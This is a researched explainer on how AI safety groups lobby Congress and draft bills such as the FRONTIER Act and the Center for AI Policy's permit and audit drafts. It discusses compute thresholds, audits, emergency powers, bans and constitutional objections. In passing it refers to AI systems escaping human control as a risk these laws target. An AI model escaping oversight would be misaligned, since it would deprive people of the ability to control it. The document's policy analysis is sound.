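# How AI safety advocates lobby Congress and write model legislation

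## How a federal AI bill moves and who lobbies for one

Since 2023, a small number of nonprofits have tried to persuade the U.S. Congress to regulate the most capable AI systems. They fear that these systems could help someone kill large numbers of people or could escape human control. The groups draft legal text, brief lawmakers and their aides, testify at hearings, and campaign for or against other people's bills. Some offer model legislation, which is complete bill text that a lawmaker can adopt in whole or in part. Others offer only a framework, a short statement of what a bill should contain.

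Congress has enacted little of what AI safety advocates want. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), last updated on August 3, lists dozens of AI bills but shows only one signed into law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which punishes publishing sexual images without consent. The tracker covers selected topics and leaves out AI provisions in larger laws. Four months later, the Associated Press, in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), found no clear consensus in Congress on which core ideas a final law should contain.

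### From draft to signature

Only a member of Congress can introduce a bill, so an outside group with a finished text still needs a sponsor. The sponsor normally sends the text to the chamber's Office of Legislative Counsel, whose nonpartisan lawyers put it into statutory form. Before introducing a large bill, sponsors may publish a discussion draft and invite comment. Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, did this with their Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

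Once a bill is introduced in the House, the Speaker refers it to every committee whose subject it touches, and each committee can hold up its part by not acting. The Great American AI Act ran to 269 pages and covered everything from cybersecurity to teacher training. Filed whole, it would have gone to as many as eight committees, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Its drafters split it up, which let the easier parts advance separately, and eleven bills cleared the House Science Committee in July. The contested part, safety rules for the largest models, became the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that bill going to Energy and Commerce on July 23, with a second referral to Science.

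The committee chair decides whether a bill gets a hearing, where witnesses speak and members question them, and whether it then gets a markup, where members amend the text and vote on whether to advance it. A chair can block a bill by doing nothing, and most bills die that way. House members can force a bill out of committee with a discharge petition, but that takes 218 signatures and seldom works.

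A bill that clears committee needs time on the floor. In the House, the majority's leaders control the calendar, and the Rules Committee, which answers to them, sets the terms of debate. Leaders can also use a faster process for uncontroversial bills, which allows no floor amendments and requires support from two-thirds of those voting. As of September 17, none of the eleven Science Committee bills had reached the floor. "It is a frustratingly slow process," Obernolte told a broadband conference that day. He hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a December floor vote on a recombined package.

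A bill can stall at more points in the Senate. The majority leader sets the schedule, a single senator can slow a bill by refusing the unanimous consent the chamber relies on, and 41 senators can block it by denying cloture, the vote to end debate, which normally requires 60 votes. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that on November 9 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permitting and data center costs, but senators still had to work through amendments before a final vote.

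Both chambers must pass identical text. Their leaders and committee chairs settle differences in a conference committee or by sending amendments back and forth, and either side can let the talks lapse. The president then signs or vetoes the bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Any bill that has not become law when a Congress ends expires. If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before January 3, 2027, it will have to be reintroduced under a new number.

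*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will have majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate in the new Congress. A united Democratic caucus would still need four Republican senators for cloture. It would need eleven, plus about thirty House Republicans, to override a veto by President Trump. Groups that want a law in 2027 therefore need to keep lobbying both parties.

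### Chairs, staff and bills that must pass

Because committee chairs hold so much power, they defend their territory. In June 2026 the *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026) noted that Sen. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, planned a July markup on AI and children's online safety but had not indicated which proposals he would take up. Everyone with a bill in the area had to wait for him. Lau and colleagues write that after the midterm elections, some incoming House committee leaders lobbied against a proposed select panel on AI because it would cut into their jurisdictions. More than two dozen House members formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus that month. A caucus can help write bills and gather support for them, but it cannot mark them up.

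Advocates' daily contact is mostly with staff, who work either in a member's personal office or for a committee. A personal office has a chief of staff, a legislative director and a few legislative assistants, each of whom may cover technology along with several unrelated subjects. These aides can recommend that their boss sponsor or cosponsor a bill. Committee staff work for the chair or for the ranking member, the senior member of the minority party. They specialize, and they plan hearings, suggest witnesses and prepare the text that members mark up. A group that wins over a dozen personal offices may still get nowhere if it fails to persuade the committee's staff director. Experience in these jobs is therefore worth money, and *Federal Affairs*, a job advertisement from the advocacy group Encode, mentions former chiefs of staff, committee staff directors and chief counsels.

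A provision needs no floor time of its own if lawmakers attach it to a must-pass annual bill, such as the defense authorization act (the NDAA) or an appropriations bill. The chairs and ranking members of the Armed Services and Appropriations committees, along with party leaders, then decide what stays in the final text. Encode says its provision on nuclear weapons became law this way, in the NDAA for fiscal year 2025. The provision made it federal policy that AI must not compromise nuclear safeguards and that a launch requires positive action by the president. In November 2026, lawmakers of both parties were trying to add limits on AI chip exports to the next NDAA. This route suits narrow provisions on defense or trade better than a whole regulatory regime, and opponents of regulation can use it too.

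### Three terms that set a bill's reach

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Bills need a test that a company can apply to itself, usually a compute threshold, which is based on the amount of calculation used in training. The FRONTIER Act covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Drafters often add a financial threshold so that the heaviest duties fall on the largest firms. The June discussion draft set this at $500 million in annual revenue, according to Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026).

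Catastrophic risk means the risk of mass casualties or very large damage, and each bill sets its own thresholds. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and foreign rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that American state bills set them at 50 to 100 deaths or about $1 billion in damage. A federal draft that the AI company Anthropic shared with members of Congress in 2026 uses similar thresholds. It would let the government seek to halt a model only if it was foreseeable that the model might soon kill or gravely injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident the leading laboratories had recently disclosed was that severe. Much of the advocates' difficulty comes from asking Congress to act against a harm that has not yet happened.

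Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. Trahan's office said the June draft would override, for example, a California law that requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. A federal ceiling overrides even stricter state rules, while a federal floor overrides only weaker ones, so under a floor California could still require more than federal law does. Trahan moved from a ceiling toward a floor on November 19, when she released an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would preserve state laws that are more protective.

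### The groups

The Center for AI Policy, which operated from 2023 to 2025, had the most direct program of these groups. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, described its mission as convincing Congress to pass strong AI safety legislation. The center wrote a full bill before it ran out of money.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a San Francisco research nonprofit, is a 501(c)(4), a tax category that lets nonprofits lobby without the limits placed on charities. Its *Action Fund Policy Priorities* lists tighter export controls on AI chips, a chip registry, whistleblower protection and "know-your-customer" reporting by providers of advanced models. The document is undated and still refers to the AI Safety Institute, a name the government dropped in June 2025, so it may lag behind what the group now says in meetings.

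Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is led by its president, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman. Its *Our Priorities* calls on Congress to establish in law the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests models by voluntary agreement, and to require tests of advanced systems for dangerous capabilities. ARI opposes preempting state law until strong federal safeguards exist. In July 2026, its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* faulted the new bill for overriding state law immediately when the federal replacement would take years to build.

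Sneha Revanur founded Encode in 2020, while in high school. It has staff in Washington, works against federal preemption, and claims some credit for both the TAKE IT DOWN Act and the nuclear provision. The Secure AI Project wants state and federal law to require large developers to publish their safety protocols and to protect whistleblowers from retaliation, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site.

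Other groups want Congress to help stop a technology rather than supervise it. ControlAI seeks a global ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence, and says it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff, combined, since mid-2025. It also says it will not support policies that do not address the risk of extinction. Read strictly, that excludes much of ARI's list.

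The Future of Life Institute (FLI) became widely known for its March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. It has since called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely and the public accepts it. The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, argues for an international agreement to halt work toward superintelligence. Leaders of both organizations testified alongside ControlAI's staff in Canadian parliamentary hearings (Andrea, 2026, *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*). The AI Policy Network, a Washington lobbying group, presses the federal government to prepare for AI that matches people across most kinds of work.

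### Federal milestones, May 2023 to December 2026

- May 16, 2023: OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tells a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful models.
- September 8, 2023: Sens. Richard Blumenthal (D-Conn.) and Josh Hawley (R-Mo.) publish a framework built on licensing.
- October 30, 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which obliges developers to report very large training runs.
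- April 2024: The Center for AI Policy publishes its model bill, and four senators led by Mitt Romney (R-Utah) publish a framework on extreme risks.
- May 15, 2024: A bipartisan Senate group under Majority Leader Chuck Schumer (D-N.Y.) issues a policy roadmap for AI.
- December 23, 2024: Biden signs the NDAA that contains the nuclear provision.
- January 20, 2025: President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
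- May 19, 2025: The TAKE IT DOWN Act becomes law.
- June 2025: The Commerce Department renames its AI Safety Institute CAISI.
- July 1, 2025: The Senate votes 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- September 29, 2025: Hawley and Blumenthal introduce a bill for mandatory testing before deployment, which ARI backs in MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*.
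- December 11, 2025: Trump orders a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws.
- March 20, 2026: The White House asks Congress for a light national standard and, as IAPP's *A View from DC* notes, for no new AI rulemaking body.
- June 2, 2026: Trump signs an order that sets up voluntary government access to frontier models before release.
- June 4, 2026: Obernolte and Trahan release the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft.
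- July 23, 2026: House members introduce the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act; the second, says Rep. Ted Lieu's office (2026), would let Homeland Security order emergency action against dangerous systems.
- September 2026: Sen. Bernie Sanders (I-Vt.) and Rep. Greg Casar (D-Texas) introduce the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.
- September 14, 2026: Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws.
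- September 29, 2026: Six technology executives sign a voluntary safety accord with Trump.
- November 3, 2026: Democrats win both chambers of Congress.
- November 19, 2026: Trahan outlines a FRONTIER Act that would preempt only weaker state laws.
- December 4, 2026: The Associated Press reports that lawmakers remain undecided on preemption and on whether to create a Senate committee for AI.

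## Choosing what the law should require

Before a group drafts anything, it has to decide what developers should do differently. The options range from publishing a safety plan to stopping work altogether. They differ most in who can block a model and when.

### Permits and government tests

Under a licensing law, a developer may not train or release a covered model until an agency approves it. The developer has the burden of proof, so an unresolved safety question delays the model. The Center for AI Policy's first model bill, in April 2024, would have required separate permits for hardware, training, deployment and possession of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training and uses to run. Rep. Pramila Jayapal (D-Wash.) would license the company as well. Her framework, as described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*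 (2026), would require Congress itself to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more, with renewal every ten years. It does not define "AI company."

The best argument for permits is that some releases are irreversible, because nobody can recall a model's weights once a developer publishes them. But permits require a regulator with wide discretion, which must decide quickly and without favoritism and needs staff who understand the models about as well as the developers do. In *RTFB*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through the 2024 bill clause by clause and found most of the approval criteria unspecified. The agency would have scored applicants partly on reputation, which he thought could shut out newcomers or a disfavored owner such as Elon Musk. A company could also spend a very large sum on a system without knowing what would win approval.

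Mandatory government evaluation requires less of developers. A developer must submit its model for testing but may release it whatever the result, unless the law adds a veto. The developer would still find a documented danger hard to ignore, in public or in court. The government needs secure computing facilities and specialists to run the tests, but it has classified knowledge about weapons that private testers lack. According to CSIS, CAISI already has testing agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, which a mandate could build on. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill of 2025 would instead give the job to the Energy Department.

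The main weakness is that testing depends on the capacity and will of whichever administration is in office. In spring 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, spoke of releasing models only "after they've been proven safe." The executive order that followed in June made participation voluntary.

### Private audits and published plans

Outside evaluators already examine some models, but only by invitation. Green-Lowe argues that this gives them little bargaining power, so companies often show them a preview version, and the work is rushed or incomplete. He proposes that the law require companies to undergo audits, with a small government office that checks the auditors' work and can block deployment if an audit falls short. He prefers this to voluntary standards because a single holdout could release something dangerous, and he notes that OpenAI broke a promise to spend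 20 percent of its computing power on safety research.

Two groups can both say they support mandatory audits and want very different laws. An audit law that lets the government block a release is close to a licensing law. The House discussion draft of June 2026 would have required audits twice a year by private organizations, with $100 million a year for CAISI to set standards and oversee the program, but IAPP notes that no agency could have stopped a release.

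Audits spare the government from hiring many testers, which also makes them easier to sell to Republicans. But as in accounting, an auditor has a reason to please the developer if the developer picks and pays it. The June draft would also have shielded auditors from liability, removing one incentive to be strict. Qualified people are scarce, too, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models lets a company skip outside evaluation if it cannot find adequate experts. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants audits for every frontier developer, told the Associated Press that more powerful models are harder to oversee. That difficulty strengthens the case for requiring audits, but it also makes a clean audit less trustworthy.

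State legislatures have been wary of requiring outside evaluation. CSIS found that New York and California both dropped the requirement from the final versions of their frontier AI laws, while Illinois kept it.

Both states settled on published safety plans. The developer publishes which severe risks it looks for and what it will do about them, and it reports serious incidents. California gives developers 15 days to report most incidents and 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. The government needs little more than an office to receive the reports and lawyers to enforce the plans. All nine of the laws, bills and voluntary frameworks that CSIS compared contain some version of this duty, which is the best evidence that a law requiring it can pass.

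The objection is that each company sets its own standard, so a developer with a weak plan can comply by following it. The penalties are also small. The state laws cap them at between $1 million and $3 million, according to IAPP, which is at most 0.6 percent of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue. The June draft would have allowed penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

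### Liability, emergency powers and a ban

Liability makes developers pay for the harm they cause and leaves them to work out how to avoid it. This helps when a company knows far more about its model than any official, because the government does not need to know the best safety measure. The Center for AI Policy's bill would have made developers, makers of add-on software and users jointly liable when they all contributed to a catastrophe, so that a large developer could not avoid paying damages by blaming a partner with no assets. The federal government could have sued on the public's behalf, and groups of victims could have sued once their losses reached $1 billion.

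Liability works poorly for the worst cases. A company that expects to go bankrupt after a disaster has little reason to care whether damages would be $50 billion or $500 billion, and a court award can't compensate people who have died. Compulsory insurance, which the 2024 bill would have let the regulator require, makes the company pay some of the cost in advance, if an insurer will write the policy.

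Emergency powers let officials act while an AI system is causing catastrophic harm or escaping control. Green-Lowe concedes that they would come too late in a very fast crisis and that ordinary legislation could handle a very slow one. He wants them for crises that unfold over days or weeks, when officials without clear authority might hesitate, or overreact and nationalize the whole industry. To use these powers, the government must know where the machines are, and in 2025 it had no list of the country's data centers. His bill therefore included identity checks on customers of the largest data centers and reports from wholesalers that sold at least 100 specialized chips in a quarter.

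Critics worry about giving a president the power to shut down a company. Anthropic's draft bill addresses this by letting only the Commerce Department act, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, according to Baker Botts. But if a model were escaping, there might not be much time for a hearing.

A ban or pause forbids developing AI systems, usually those above some level of capability or compute. The case for it is strongest if nobody knows how to control a system smarter than people, because testing such a system might come too late. The government would have to define the forbidden work, find anyone doing it and persuade other countries to stop too. Opponents argue that a ban gives up large benefits because of an unproven danger, and that if China does not join, the United States would only fall behind.

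They also raise the China argument against audits. Green-Lowe answers that there is a moderate chance China would avoid building an uncontrollable system. He thinks this outweighs the very small chance both that reckless development would produce an AI loyal to its makers and that three weeks of extra testing would let China take the lead. He doesn't put numbers on these chances, and his argument depends heavily on the delay being only three weeks, so a year-long permit process would be harder to defend this way.

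### Is a permit a prior restraint?

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the 2024 bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint" in a statement that thezvi reproduced. A prior restraint is a rule that forbids speech in advance or requires official permission for it, and courts presume such rules invalid. The doctrine may apply to AI because courts have recognized that computer code can express ideas. Duffield's best precedent is *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), in which a Ninth Circuit panel struck down a license requirement for exporting encryption source code. The court withdrew that opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, so the opinion is not binding.

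Defenders of permits can reply that the government is regulating what a system does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that code is speech but still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order was aimed at the program's function. Model weights look further from speech than source code does, since no person writes or reads them. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal trial judge in Florida declined in May 2025 to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. The ruling was preliminary, and a higher court could well disagree.

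A second reply is about procedure. Even for films, which are plainly speech, the Supreme Court said in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) that a licensing system could be constitutional if the censor carried the burden of proof, decided quickly and went promptly to court. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), it rejected a permit rule for newspaper racks because the rule gave the mayor unguided discretion. The 2024 bill, with its open-ended criteria and its score for reputation, would have been vulnerable to the same objection. Deadlines and objective tests would help, as would involving a judge, as Anthropic's draft does, although a court order against publication is itself a prior restraint if the material is speech.

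Congress has never required a permit for AI, so no court has ruled on one. Duffield's objection seems stronger against a permit to publish weights than against a permit to run a training cluster. Mandatory publication also has a constitutional problem, because the First Amendment limits compelled speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) the Ninth Circuit ruled against parts of a California law that made social media companies report on their content policies.

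### Audits or a ban

AI safety advocates disagree about what to ask Congress for, even when they agree about the danger. In his 2025 fundraising appeal, Green-Lowe wrote that raising a ban or pause on superintelligence research with congressional staff tended to produce "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting." He said that proposing mandatory audits brought respectful interest, return invitations, meetings with more senior staff and requests to edit bills. He granted that a global moratorium would probably protect people better if countries could enact and enforce one, but he saw no way for his group to bring that about.

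The claim draws on his group's experience in 406 congressional meetings. But it is one organization's account of its own strategy, written to raise money for that strategy, and he does not say in how many meetings his group tested each request. The claim is consistent with what Congress published at the time. By his account, the two AI reports that Congress produced in 2023 and 2024 used the words "existential" and "alignment" only in two footnotes that dismissed such risks.

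Groups that ask for a ban have since had a better reception than Green-Lowe's account would predict. ControlAI's briefings in Congress are weak evidence of this, since a briefing is not an endorsement and ControlAI counts the briefings itself. The Sanders-Casar bill to ban superintelligence is stronger evidence, as is the election in November 2026 of William Lawrence, a Michigan Democrat who had called for a pause in AI development. Crowell & Moring wrote that month that bipartisan support was emerging for proposals that included bans on superintelligence, though neither named sponsor of the September bill is a Republican. Green-Lowe may have been right about the offices he visited before mid-2025, but by late 2026 at least some members were willing to propose a ban.

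Advocates also disagree about what an audit law would lead to. Green-Lowe argues that a government ordered to halt AI research tomorrow would need at least several months to find the chips, hire experts and agree on which models count as advanced. His bill would start that work at once, which makes it useful even to someone who wants a moratorium. A moratorium supporter can answer that Congress rarely returns to a subject soon after legislating on it, and that passing an audit law might persuade members that they had dealt with the problem. Neither side can cite a federal law that settles the question.

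### Which developers the law would cover

Whether a law covers an AI developer usually depends on compute or revenue, which the developer can know before training begins. Testing a model's capabilities measures the danger more directly, but the developer can't know whether the law applies until it has built the model.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks training runs, publishes compute estimates that allow a rough test of the usual thresholds. The table applies these thresholds to seven models. The figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, comes from a standard approximation that counts six operations per active parameter for each token (a short piece of text) of training data. DeepSeek reports 49 billion active parameters and more than 32 trillion tokens, which gives about 9.4 × 10^24 operations, excluding any later fine-tuning.

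| Model | Estimated training FLOP | Over 10^24 | Over 10^25 | Over 10^26 | Developer earns over $500 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.4 × 10^24 | Yes | Just under | No | Not public |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2.1 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 6.4 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 1.5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |
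| Grok 3 (xAI) | 4.6 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, on projections |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, on projections |

The lowest threshold, 10^24, covers all seven, along with many models that are clearly not frontier models. In mid-2025 Epoch AI knew of 33 models above 10^25 and at least 324 above 10^23, so the number above 10^24 was somewhere between those counts. Grok 4, which Epoch still listed in September 2026 as the largest known training run, used about 500 times as much compute as a model at this threshold.

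Raising the threshold to 10^25 operations would exclude most small models, but also DeepSeek V4 Pro, which falls about 6 percent short. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek is back among the leading open weights models* (2026) ranked it second among models with downloadable weights that April. Fine-tuning might push it over the threshold, depending on how the statute counts training computation. The threshold is also now modest for the largest companies. A laboratory with the equivalent of a million Nvidia H100 chips could train dozens of models on the scale of GPT-4 at once, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million at the end of 2025.

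Even specialists disagree about which developers the FRONTIER Act's 10^26 threshold covers. In May 2026, CSIS cited Epoch AI in counting three models above it: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. Epoch's own list puts GPT-4.5 below the threshold and Claude Opus 4 above it, with a likely range for Opus 4 of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Epoch allows for errors of a factor of 3, 10 or 30 in either direction, depending on how much a developer has disclosed. Developers know their own figures, so they can still comply, but Congress and outside watchdogs are partly guessing.

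The number of models above the compute threshold will probably also grow. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models over 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with scenarios from 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. A fixed threshold would therefore cover more companies each year unless someone has the power to raise it.

Adding the $500 million revenue test does not affect the models at the top of this table, since their developers all have more revenue than that. But it would exempt a laboratory that is funded by investors and sells nothing, however large its training runs. Anthropic's June 2026 framework addresses this by also covering large-model developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

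None of these figures measures what a model can do. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes OpenAI's GPT-5 as smaller than Grok 4 and reports that Grok 4 was not markedly better. GPT-5 scores 150.0 on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, and Grok 4 scores 147.4. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, justified his veto of a 2024 safety bill by warning that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous as the ones it covered.

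The European Union lets its AI Office designate a model even if it falls below the compute threshold. An American version would again give officials the discretion that made the 2024 permits vulnerable, unless Congress specified in the statute which test results trigger a designation.

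## Writing a full model bill: the Center for AI Policy's drafts

A group that wants licensing or audits must decide who administers them, which companies they cover, how long a review may take and what happens to a company that ignores the result. The Center for AI Policy answered these questions in full in two drafts, one in 2024 and one in 2025. Green-Lowe did much of the work. He joined as legislative director and stayed responsible for the text after he took over the organization. He had been a product safety litigator and a compliance counselor for homeless shelters. He wrote that litigation showed him how many loopholes lie between a law and justice, and that compliance work showed him the harm red tape does. The 2024 draft reflects his litigation experience more than his compliance work.

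The Center for AI Policy posted that draft, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, on March 11, 2024, and formally launched it on April 9. In its *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), the group tied the draft to one part of a 284-page action plan by Gladstone AI, a consultancy. The group's *Release* (2024) lists six key provisions, including a new agency, hardware monitoring, criminal penalties and emergency powers. The list omits permits, which drew much of the criticism, though the announcement mentions them elsewhere.

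### A new agency and its tiers

The act would have created a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, led by a presidential appointee confirmed by the Senate. According to Mowshowitz, who quoted or summarized most of the text, the agency's senior officials could not own AI stocks or have worked at a frontier laboratory in the previous three years, and they could not lobby for three years after leaving. These rules guard against officials who expect to return to the industry, but they also exclude many of the people who best understand the newest models. To attract other candidates, the draft let the agency hire faster than usual and pay 150 percent of base salary in many positions.

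The agency would have sorted AI systems by level of concern. A system trained with fewer than 10^24 operations started at the lowest level and carried no duties. At 10^24 or more, it became a medium-concern system, and its developer had to register a training plan and test the system every month. The plan had to cover the location, purpose, maximum compute and final benchmark scores, even though it was due before training began. If the system reached 80 percent on any of several listed benchmarks, the developer had to stop training and report it.

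The system then became high-concern and needed permits, as did any system at or very near the frontier or with a capability that posed a major security risk.

Beyond these, the draft provided for "extremely high-concern" systems. The agency would define them within 12 months and write rules for deploying them within 30 months. It would consider whether the developer had mathematical proof that the system was aligned, meaning that it reliably does what its makers intend, and whether the system was inherently unable to copy itself or help with weapons of mass destruction. Mowshowitz thought hardly any system in this class could pass with current techniques. If he was right, the draft would in effect ban nearly all such systems, and the agency would decide later which systems those were.

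### Eleven filings for one model

Suppose a midsize company in 2024 plans to train a general-purpose assistant with 3 × 10^24 operations, about a seventh of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. It registers its plan and starts training. In the fourth month the model scores 82 percent on a listed benchmark, so the company stops and reports the result. To finish and sell the model, it now needs separate permits for its chip cluster, the training run, the weights and deployment to a stated group of users. Each permit covers only what the company described in the application, so later changes start the process again.

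| Event | What the company files | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It plans the training run | Training plan | 1 |
| The model passes 80 percent on a benchmark | Report to the agency | 2 |
| It wants to finish and release the model | Applications for hardware, training, weights and deployment permits | 6 |
| It adds many more chips to the cluster | New hardware application | 7 |
| It trains the model to operate a web browser | New training, weights and deployment applications | 10 |
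| It opens the service to the public as well as businesses | New deployment application | 11 |

Nine of the eleven filings are permit applications. Randomly selected panels of three, helped by private technical evaluators, would have decided each one within 60 days if the agency had enough staff. If the company filed its first three applications together and the fourth after training, the reviews would add about 120 days before the first release. Filing the four one at a time would double the delay.

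The burden also depends on what counts as a change. A company would have to reapply to add a feature it had not declared, but Mowshowitz could not tell what a feature was. He asked Google's chatbot, Gemini, and its tentative answer was that a button for clearing the chat history might count but an improvement in the model's efficiency would not. He pointed out that the efficiency gain matters more for safety.

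Some products would have qualified for a fast track, with an application form of less than two pages. The draft's examples included self-driving cars, weather forecasting, fraud detection, search engines and image generators. Mowshowitz objected that the danger depends mainly on what the underlying system can do, rather than on what its owner uses it for. Jules Robins, who read the bill at Mowshowitz's invitation, had the same concern. A developer could, for example, train a powerful model to predict supply and demand and end up with a system that could do much more than forecast markets.

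### The case against the 2024 draft

The panels would have scored applications against a different rubric for each permit. For a training permit, the rubric covered the developer's theory of how capabilities would develop, its plan for halting if the model departed from that theory, and its protection against the model escaping during training. Mowshowitz liked most of the contents, but he disliked the open-ended criteria, the score for reputation, and the points system itself. He wanted more of the items turned into fixed requirements, though he recognized that a company determined to get around the rules can exploit any fixed list, so a law without discretion has to be stricter for everyone.

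The draft was least coherent on models with downloadable weights. It told the agency to weigh the benefits of open development fairly and to make no automatic decisions. But the deployment rubric rewarded developers for being able to trace how people used a model, prevent dangerous modifications and shut the model down. A developer who publishes the weights gives up all three abilities. Mowshowitz counted five of eight criteria that such a model would fail. He thought that high-concern models with open weights should be illegal and that the draft's logic implied a ban. Supporters of open weights could agree with him about the logic and ask why the drafters had not stated this outcome.

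Robins also thought the appeals process was too favorable to companies, because wrongly approving a dangerous model would do more harm than wrongly rejecting a safe one. A rejected company could appeal to a board that was free to consider the case afresh, and then to a court. He said the draft partly remedied this by giving a second official legal standing to challenge an agency head who was not cautious enough.

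The criminal penalties were flawed because they gave companies that expected a refusal a reason not to apply for a permit. Training a model after the agency refused a permit was a felony, punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison, while using or improving a frontier model without asking for a permit was a misdemeanor, punishable by up to a year.

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favors light regulation of technology, criticized the agency's independence. In Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, he wrote that the draft tried to exempt the administrator from the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress strike down new regulations. That overstates the clause Mowshowitz quotes, which let urgent rules skip a waiting period but left Congress able to disapprove them.

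A neighboring clause, which is much harder to defend, would have made it easier for the agency to reissue a rule that Congress had struck down. Normally, an agency may not reissue such a rule in substantially the same form. The draft would have treated a rule as new if it changed one important threshold or consequence by at least 20 percent. If Congress rejected a rule with a $10 million fine, the agency could have reissued it with a $12 million fine. Mowshowitz, who supported most of the bill, wanted this clause removed.

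Another clause called for judges to amend any unconstitutional provision so that it still reduced major security risks as far as the Constitution allowed. Matt Mittelsteadt, another critic, took this to mean that AI was too scary for the Constitution to apply. Mowshowitz thought the clause was good law. It probably would have had little effect, because the Supreme Court said in *United States v. Stevens* (2010) that it would not rewrite a law to make it constitutional, yet the drafters had given opponents something easy to attack.

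The emergency powers caused the sharpest public exchange. The president could have declared an AI emergency for up to a year, suspended permits, seized model weights and halted frontier development. Chilson added that the administrator could shut down the whole frontier industry for six months on his own authority. Green-Lowe replied in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that the emergency powers would lapse after two months without presidential approval. Both numbers could come from the same clause if the president could extend the administrator's order to six months, but then the administrator could not have acted alone for all six.

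Green-Lowe's other replies were weaker. He wrote that the act explicitly exempted weather models, but by Mowshowitz's account they still had to file the short form. Chilson had also objected that open-source projects would have to verify and track their users. Green-Lowe answered that such projects would pay no application fees and that regulators would have to treat them fairly, which doesn't address whether they would have to track users.

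### The 2025 rewrite

Mowshowitz also showed the 2024 draft to an acquaintance who had done political work outside AI. The acquaintance found it professionally written but thought creating a new agency was a serious mistake. An existing department would already have managers and enforcement staff. The group's second version, the Responsible AI Act, still created a new agency but gave it a smaller role. Green-Lowe called the new scheme more "Republican-friendly" because it relied more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy and administrative law.

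The Center for AI Policy (2025) announced the new text on April 29. An independent auditor would examine a frontier system and certify that its safeguards were sufficient to prevent catastrophe. A Frontier AI Administration would then review the audit and could require more safeguards before issuing a deployment permit. The Administration, the small office that Green-Lowe wanted to check the auditors' work, would have had special hiring powers. Auditors would do most of the evaluation, but a covered company still could not deploy without the government's permission, so the prior-restraint objection would apply.

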